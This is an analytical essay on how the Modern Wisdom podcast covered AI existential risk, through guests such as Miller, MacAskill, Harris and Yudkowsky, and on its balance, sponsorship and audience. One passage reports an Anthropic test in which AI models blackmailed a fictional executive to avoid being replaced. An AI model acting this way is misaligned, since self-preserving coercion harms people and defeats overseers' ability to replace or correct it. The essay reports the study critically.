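Miller teaches evolutionary psychology at the University of New Mexico and has been on Modern Wisdom more than once. The July 2023 episode, *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?*, is the only one of his known to focus on AI. Williamson lists its questions: the key risks from AI, the three biggest existential risks, whether building a general AI would be like creating a god or a demon, and whether language models could become conscious just by getting more powerful. The list doesn't include Miller's answers. His answer on consciousness is less important because the case he makes elsewhere doesn't require AI to be conscious.

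Miller worked on neural networks as a graduate student at Stanford. He drifted away from the field after his first child was born in 1996, partly because he had begun to doubt it was an ethical career. In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, he told Shapira that he put the chance of doom at 50%. His main scenario there is an arms race that ends in an unaligned superintelligence, but he also worries about deliberate misuse of AI by people such as religious extremists. He thinks alignment may be impossible or may take millennia, and questions the need to hurry.

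In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, an interview with Keller within months of the Modern Wisdom episode, Miller stressed social risks. He thought mass unemployment would take away people's self-esteem and sense of purpose as well as their wages, and even make them less attractive to partners. He also expected the AI industry to use its own systems for propaganda within five or ten years, after which an honest public debate about AI would be very difficult.

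Miller first set out his idea about stigma in an essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). He wrote it for a contest on how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental work a person can, would arrive by 2043. Miller argued that the public might come to see AI research as evil and cut off the talent and money that most forecasters assumed would keep flowing into the field.

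Miller expected the anger to start with harms that ordinary people can see. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lost their jobs would have the education, savings and free time to organise. Sexual uses of AI would disgust people, and terrorists might use hacked cars or drones. AI researchers would then find that their friends avoided them and their families were ashamed of them. Many could move to cybersecurity or computer games. Investors, landlords, banks and law firms would also stay away, because moral disgust spreads to anyone who deals with the offender. Laws would be easier to pass once the public wanted them, and easier to enforce because people would report secret AGI projects much as they report human traffickers. Miller's proposal therefore partly answers Williamson's question about cheating, at least in countries where people can safely report their own government.

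The essay predicts all this without saying whether it would be good. Miller had become an advocate by the time he spoke to Keller. He argued that stigma would work faster than regulation and that "cancel culture", which had been used against him, might as well serve a legitimate cause. In 2025 he took the campaign to a conference of American nationalists, where he called AI developers "betrayers of our species", according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he defended stigma to a critic as "the main lever of social power that we have".

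The critic noticed that the speech was meant to build a coalition but listed "rationalists" among the enemies of religion, even though that community includes many of the people who have worked longest on AI safety. Stigma works best when nearly everyone shares it. If conservatives come to despise AI as a left-wing project, some people on the left may start defending it.

Readers of the original essay on LessWrong raised deeper objections, which Miller answered in the comments. One doubted that disgust could stop something so profitable and pointed out that sexual content hadn't got the internet banned. Another expected people to be outraged about job losses and fake pornography rather than the far more powerful systems that pose most of the danger. Miller replied that the supposed benefits of AGI are speculative, and that stigma had held back behaviour genetics and intelligence research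 even though they also promised large benefits. He added that a few million committed people would be enough, but admitted he was quite unsure whether moral instincts could work on a global scale.

Miller's fields are a weak comparison, because behaviour genetics never offered anyone a trillion-dollar business or a military advantage. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison. Miller says that international bans came fairly easily after the First World War, but the 1925 agreement banned only their use. Countries didn't sign a treaty against making and keeping them until 1993.

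Harris told Williamson that after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, many people cancelled ChatGPT and subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude rose. In this more recent test, a company did lose customers to public anger, but they went to another company in the same race. Miller's argument depends on people turning against the whole industry, and Harris also said trillions of dollars were still going into it. The essay's deadline is 2043, so Miller could still be proved right, but stigma would do little good if it came after AGI.

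### MacAskill: why waiting might be worth it

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which came out at about the time of his episode, argues for *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It has three main premises:

- Future people matter. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and a child steps on it, the injury is just as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years.
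- There could be a huge number of them. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have been around for roughly 300,000. The remaining 700,000 years would hold 10,000 lifetimes of 70 years each. With eight billion people per lifetime, that makes 80 trillion people.
- People alive today can affect how those lives go, or whether they happen at all.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Somebody in the year 1000 who wanted to help the people of today would not have known how, and most good deeds fade out or have effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill replies that a few events are different because nothing later undoes them, such as extinction and what he calls value lock-in, where one set of values becomes dominant and stays so indefinitely.

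AI could cause either. No reliable record of what he told Williamson about AI has turned up, so the book is the best guide to his thinking at the time. In it he points out that tyrannies have often weakened when their leaders died, but a ruler could copy an AI that shared the regime's values and keep it running for ever. A perfectly obedient AI could therefore make things worse.

People can care about AI killing everyone without being longtermists, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is already an expected loss of 80 million lives. Longtermism changes how much delay matters. Ten years is about one part in 70,000 of the future MacAskill describes, so spending a decade on safety looks like a very small sacrifice. It looks very different to a woman of 70 with a cancer that AI might have cured in five years, and she can vote in the next election, while the 80 trillion future people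 can't.

MacAskill now works on the transition to advanced AI at Forethought, a research organisation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship and the moral status of digital minds. They think people should start preparing now, because some of these decisions would come before AI was good enough to help. Like Harris, MacAskill is now largely concerned with problems that would remain even if alignment were solved.

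### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Miller thinks that governments have misunderstood the race, and one of his slogans on Shapira's show was "Whoever builds ASI first loses" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He taught Chinese undergraduates online for a year and came away thinking that China is patient, though that isn't much evidence about what its leadership would do. He told Keller that if AI is going to be good for humanity, it will still be good in a hundred years. Keller, who used to work on nuclear and missile proliferation, agreed that claims about a rival's lead are often wrong, as with the supposed "missile gap" of the Cold War. But he worried that a China cut off from American chips, with an ageing population and a weak economy, might decide that it had to act while it was still strong.

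Harris offered a different reason to slow down. He compared China to a water-skier shouting at the American motorboat to go faster, because Chinese companies learn from American models by querying them and training on the answers. He said they catch up in about ten days. That is surely too short, since the best openly released Chinese models are some months behind. But if the comparison is even roughly right, an American slowdown would slow China too, at least until Chinese companies caught up.

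Miller wanted AGI development to stop. A reader of his 2023 essay expected at least one government to decide that national security required AGI. Miller replied that the United States was the only significant competitor, so it was up to American companies to stop driving the race. That claim has become harder to defend as Chinese companies have begun to compete. A company that stopped alone could also lose users and investors to a rival, which is the problem Harris described with Anthropic.

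Williamson asked Harris whether, if he could coordinate the whole world, he would pause all model development so that safety research could catch up. Harris said that the people building the technology would prefer that, and that he agreed. If he is right about them, many of the companies' leaders already want to slow down, and the only obstacle is that they have no way to trust each other.

A binding agreement, whether Yudkowsky's treaty or something weaker, would have to come from governments. The United States and China reached a small agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Harris told Williamson that Xi had asked to put the subject on the agenda, and he takes this as evidence that rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake.

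That promise was easy to make because neither leader would want a machine launching his missiles, whatever the other side did. It put no limit on how powerful AI could become and included no inspections. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also started small. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear arms nine years later. In April 2026, Harris told Williamson that AI companies were planning to have AI improve itself within twelve months.

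## Williamson's own view and the show's influence

Williamson's interest in AI safety predates these episodes. In March 2026, he told Harris that it went back to 2017 or 2018 and that Harris was a big part of how it started (The Singju Post, 2026). He listened to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, then moved on to MacAskill, Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone he named except Alexander has since been a guest in the AI episodes.

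### What he asserts and what he asks

Williamson's own claims, which are better evidence of his beliefs than his interview questions, are mostly about incentives. He told Harris that users enjoy AI products, companies earn money from them and countries fear falling behind, so everybody pushes in the same direction. He concluded that restraint "has to come from above all of that", through an international movement. He said Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution, has the same incentives as its rivals, and he called its public image "window dressing on the top of a burning house".

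Williamson is less sure about the technology. In March 2026, on Modern Wisdom's *The collapse of modern attention (and how to get it back)* (2026), he told the computer scientist Cal Newport that he didn't use AI tools deeply enough to judge how much they had improved. Newport thought progress in language models was flattening out. A couple of weeks later Williamson raised this idea with Harris, asking whether today's models could lead to human-level AI or whether that would take a new design. He also asked Harris whether AI was an unusual danger because life would keep improving until things suddenly went wrong. Yudkowsky had described something similar to him five months earlier, with people dancing through a field of daisies that ends at a cliff. Williamson therefore sometimes tries out one guest's opinion on the next, which is sensible for someone without a technical background.

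Williamson gave Harris no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, but he said that ChatGPT was very useful to him and that he would need it on his phone. He contrasted this with social media, which people often regret using while they are still scrolling. He thought a campaign asking people to quit AI would have little chance, because quitting would make it harder for them to fix a car or understand their medical records.

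Williamson's emphasis has changed more than his level of alarm. His notes for the Russell episode in 2021 were about machines that don't do what people want. By 2026 he described that as what people had worried about "for a long time", and much of his conversation with Harris was about who would have money and power if the machines worked perfectly. Nothing he said there suggests he has become more or less convinced that AI will kill everyone.

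### How hard he presses

Williamson is persistent when he doesn't understand something. Harris argued that AI would take most jobs and send the profits to about five companies. Williamson asked where those profits would come from if nobody had an income, then wondered aloud if it was a stupid question. Harris called it confusing and moved on to an incident at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Williamson said he wanted to finish the first subject and asked again who would be putting the money in. "I mean, the truth is that I don't know," Harris replied, adding that he didn't think anybody did. It took a non-expert's question to get this admission, which is important because nobody can become a trillionaire in an economy with no customers.

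Williamson also asked Harris twice about pausing AI development. Harris, who didn't want to sound like "some kind of pause or stop person", backed a pause himself only the second time.

Another exchange went less well. Harris said the investor Peter Thiel had stuttered for 17 seconds when a journalist asked whether the human species should survive. Williamson objected that the clip was misleading out of context, so they played it with a couple of minutes of the preceding discussion. Williamson had misremembered the context, and he told Harris several times, "You're right." But he conceded more than he needed to, because Thiel does eventually answer yes.

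Williamson scrutinises claims about research less closely. Harris said that when Anthropic put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email, they blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and that other companies' models did so between 79% and 96% of the time. Williamson hadn't heard of the experiment and didn't question the numbers. They come from five of the sixteen models Anthropic tested, in a scenario its researchers had designed to leave the AI few other options. He did better with a claim he could look up. Harris said Meta was building a data centre the size of Manhattan, and a few minutes later Williamson read out that it would be four times the size of Central Park, an area less than a quarter of Manhattan's.

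### Who gets invited

Nine guests appeared in the ten episodes on AI and existential risk. Eight clearly treat an existential catastrophe as a serious possibility, though Schmachtenberger and MacAskill are concerned with much else besides AI. Patel's view is the least clear. None of the nine came on to argue that extinction from AI is far-fetched.

That count partly reflects the choice of episodes. Guests who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to spend an episode on it, so a list of episodes about the danger will mostly contain people who believe in it. A fairer comparison would cover every guest who discussed where AI is heading, including Newport.

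Newport's episode was mainly about attention and overwork, but he also talked about AI at length. He explained that companies had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably as they grew. The pattern held up to GPT-4, but then OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each built a much larger model that was only slightly better. Since then, he argued, companies had been tuning models for particular tasks. He expected perhaps 10,000 specialised products, each better than people at one thing, rather than a single system that could do everything. If he is right, Yudkowsky's superintelligence is much less likely to appear. Newport also pointed out that investors had just wiped about a trillion dollars off the big technology companies, which would be unlikely if they expected AI to automate the economy within a year or two. Although share prices are reasonable evidence about profits, they are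 poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

Williamson objected that "ChatGPT6 could come out" and ruin the forecast. Newport said it wouldn't, because the companies had tried and didn't know how. OpenAI released GPT-6 later in the year, and general-purpose models have kept improving. Newport may still be right that size alone wasn't enough to produce these improvements, but his broader forecast that such models had little room left to improve has held up poorly.

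Newport had gone further by June 2026. In Iowa PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that AI company leaders who warn of catastrophe are misleading the public and should stop. In his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues more broadly that the technology industry's visions of superintelligence owe more to science fiction than to science. If they are right, an hour and a half alone with Yudkowsky gives a fringe view a very large audience, without an opponent for listeners to compare him with.

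Newport's charge doesn't fit most of Williamson's guests, who don't run AI companies. Yudkowsky wants to stop the race those companies are in. Harris raised the suspicion himself and said his speaking fees go to his charity and that he earns nothing from *The AI Doc*, the film he had come to promote.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Still, the view that AI could cause such a catastrophe is too common among specialists to be fringe. Near-certainty is much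 rarer, and listeners who heard only Yudkowsky and Miller (who says 50%) would get an exaggerated idea of what AI researchers think.

The titles exaggerate too. STT.ai, a transcription service, lists the Harris episode as *AI Expert Warns: "This Is The Last Mistake We'll Ever Make"*, almost an exact quote from the trailer for his film. Shortform summarizes Wright's episode under the title *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?* Summify appears to list the same conversation as *Why The AI Doomers Might Be Right*, although Wright is one of the less gloomy guests.

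### OpenAI's sponsorship

In July 2026, the journalist Annie Jacobsen discussed biological weapons on episode #1127. The episode notes include the line "Get ChatGPT to explore ideas, solve problems, and learn faster", between an offer on a fitness tracker and the timestamps.

The relationship is at least four months older than that. While explaining to Harris how little time AI executives have, Williamson mentioned that "OpenAI is a partner on this show" and that he had spoken twice, briefly, to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They recorded the episode in mid-March, during the South by Southwest festival. Audible's notes for eight episodes from March and April list sponsors selling gym clothes, supplements and similar products, so the ChatGPT offer may have first appeared in the notes some time after the deal began.

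Listeners may reasonably wonder whether a company that pays the show gets gentler treatment. The Harris episode is some evidence against this, because Williamson released two hours in which his guest criticised Altman by name, accused AI companies of a "suicide race" and recommended boycotting unsafe ones. Williamson aimed his own sharpest remark at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but that is weak evidence of favouritism because he was asking whether customers who left OpenAI for Anthropic were being naive. There are far too few AI episodes from either before or after the deal for a proper test, which would compare his choice of guests and his questions across the two periods.

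### How many people watched

No reliable view count has turned up for any of the AI episodes. Dividing the channel's total of about 1.32 billion views by its roughly 1,180 episodes gives an average of about 1.1 million. A typical full episode gets fewer, because the total includes short clips and a few very popular videos raise the average.

That figure gives a rough idea of how much attention the Yudkowsky episode might have received. If it got the average 1.1 million views, and the average viewer watched 20% to 50% of its 95 minutes, people would have spent about 350,000 to 870,000 hours on it, not counting those who listened on a podcast app.

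A viewer who stopped halfway through Yudkowsky's Modern Wisdom episode would hear his prediction but not what he wants people to do about it. According to a machine-generated summary of the episode, he explains after 17 minutes why there are no second attempts, and starts on the three ways AI would kill everyone at about 20 minutes. He doesn't reach his remedy until 1 hour 18 minutes, or his advice to voters until 1 hour 24 minutes.

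A documentary can draw far more views than an average Modern Wisdom episode. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, and its first two videos there have passed 10 million and 3 million views. But the team felt it had been "circling around the central message" in both, and decided to make another video that went through the whole argument for worrying about a loss of control. A long interview has time for the whole argument, but many viewers stop watching before the end.

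Modern Wisdom is also hard to compare with Joe Rogan, The Diary of a CEO or Lex Fridman because the shows share guests. Harris had already given his warning on The Diary of a CEO in November 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed as *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes*. He also discussed the same film with Sam Harris in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*. Yampolskiy, who seems never to have been on Modern Wisdom, makes his case at length in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*. Adding up the shows' audiences would count many people several times.

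### Whether it changed anybody's mind

The easiest written reactions to find to the Yudkowsky episode come from a handful of people on LessWrong. The commenter foyle thought it was the best explanation of the dangers Yudkowsky had ever given, with sharper analogies and fewer odd mannerisms. Another reader found the analogies easy to understand and noted that Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned evolution once. A third didn't think the whole episode was worth the time and asked for the highlights. None of them describes changing their mind, but they already knew the argument and were judging how well he presented it, so their reactions are poor evidence of whether the episode persuaded other listeners.

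Research on AI safety videos mostly measures attention. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared channels by minutes watched per dollar spent, adjusted by their own ratings of the audience and the message. That helps a donor choose between channels, but a minute watched counts the same whether the viewer is persuaded or annoyed.

There is better evidence that warnings like these can raise concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People randomly assigned to read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, and remained just as worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That is a good answer to critics who think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. But reading a few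 headlines is very different from listening to Yudkowsky for 95 minutes, which might persuade people more or put them off.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In August, Pew surveyed about 5,000 adults, and 32% said they got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020. These two trends don't show that podcasts made people more worried about AI. Pew measured the rise in concern before Williamson released the episodes with Patel, Yudkowsky, Harris and Wright, and over the same years people were also using ChatGPT and reading about it.

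A national poll couldn't detect the effect of one episode. Even if Yudkowsky had persuaded 100,000 American adults, the national figure would have moved by only about 0.04 percentage points, far less than the margin of error of around 1.6 points in Pew's June survey.

Somebody could find out fairly cheaply by recruiting a few thousand people, paying a random half to listen to the Yudkowsky episode and the rest to listen to one of similar length about sleep or dating, and asking both groups about AI before and immediately afterwards. They should also ask again a couple of months later, because Harris told Williamson that viewers would finish the video feeling overwhelmed, ask an AI why their baby was burping, find the answer really helpful and forget everything the two of them had said.
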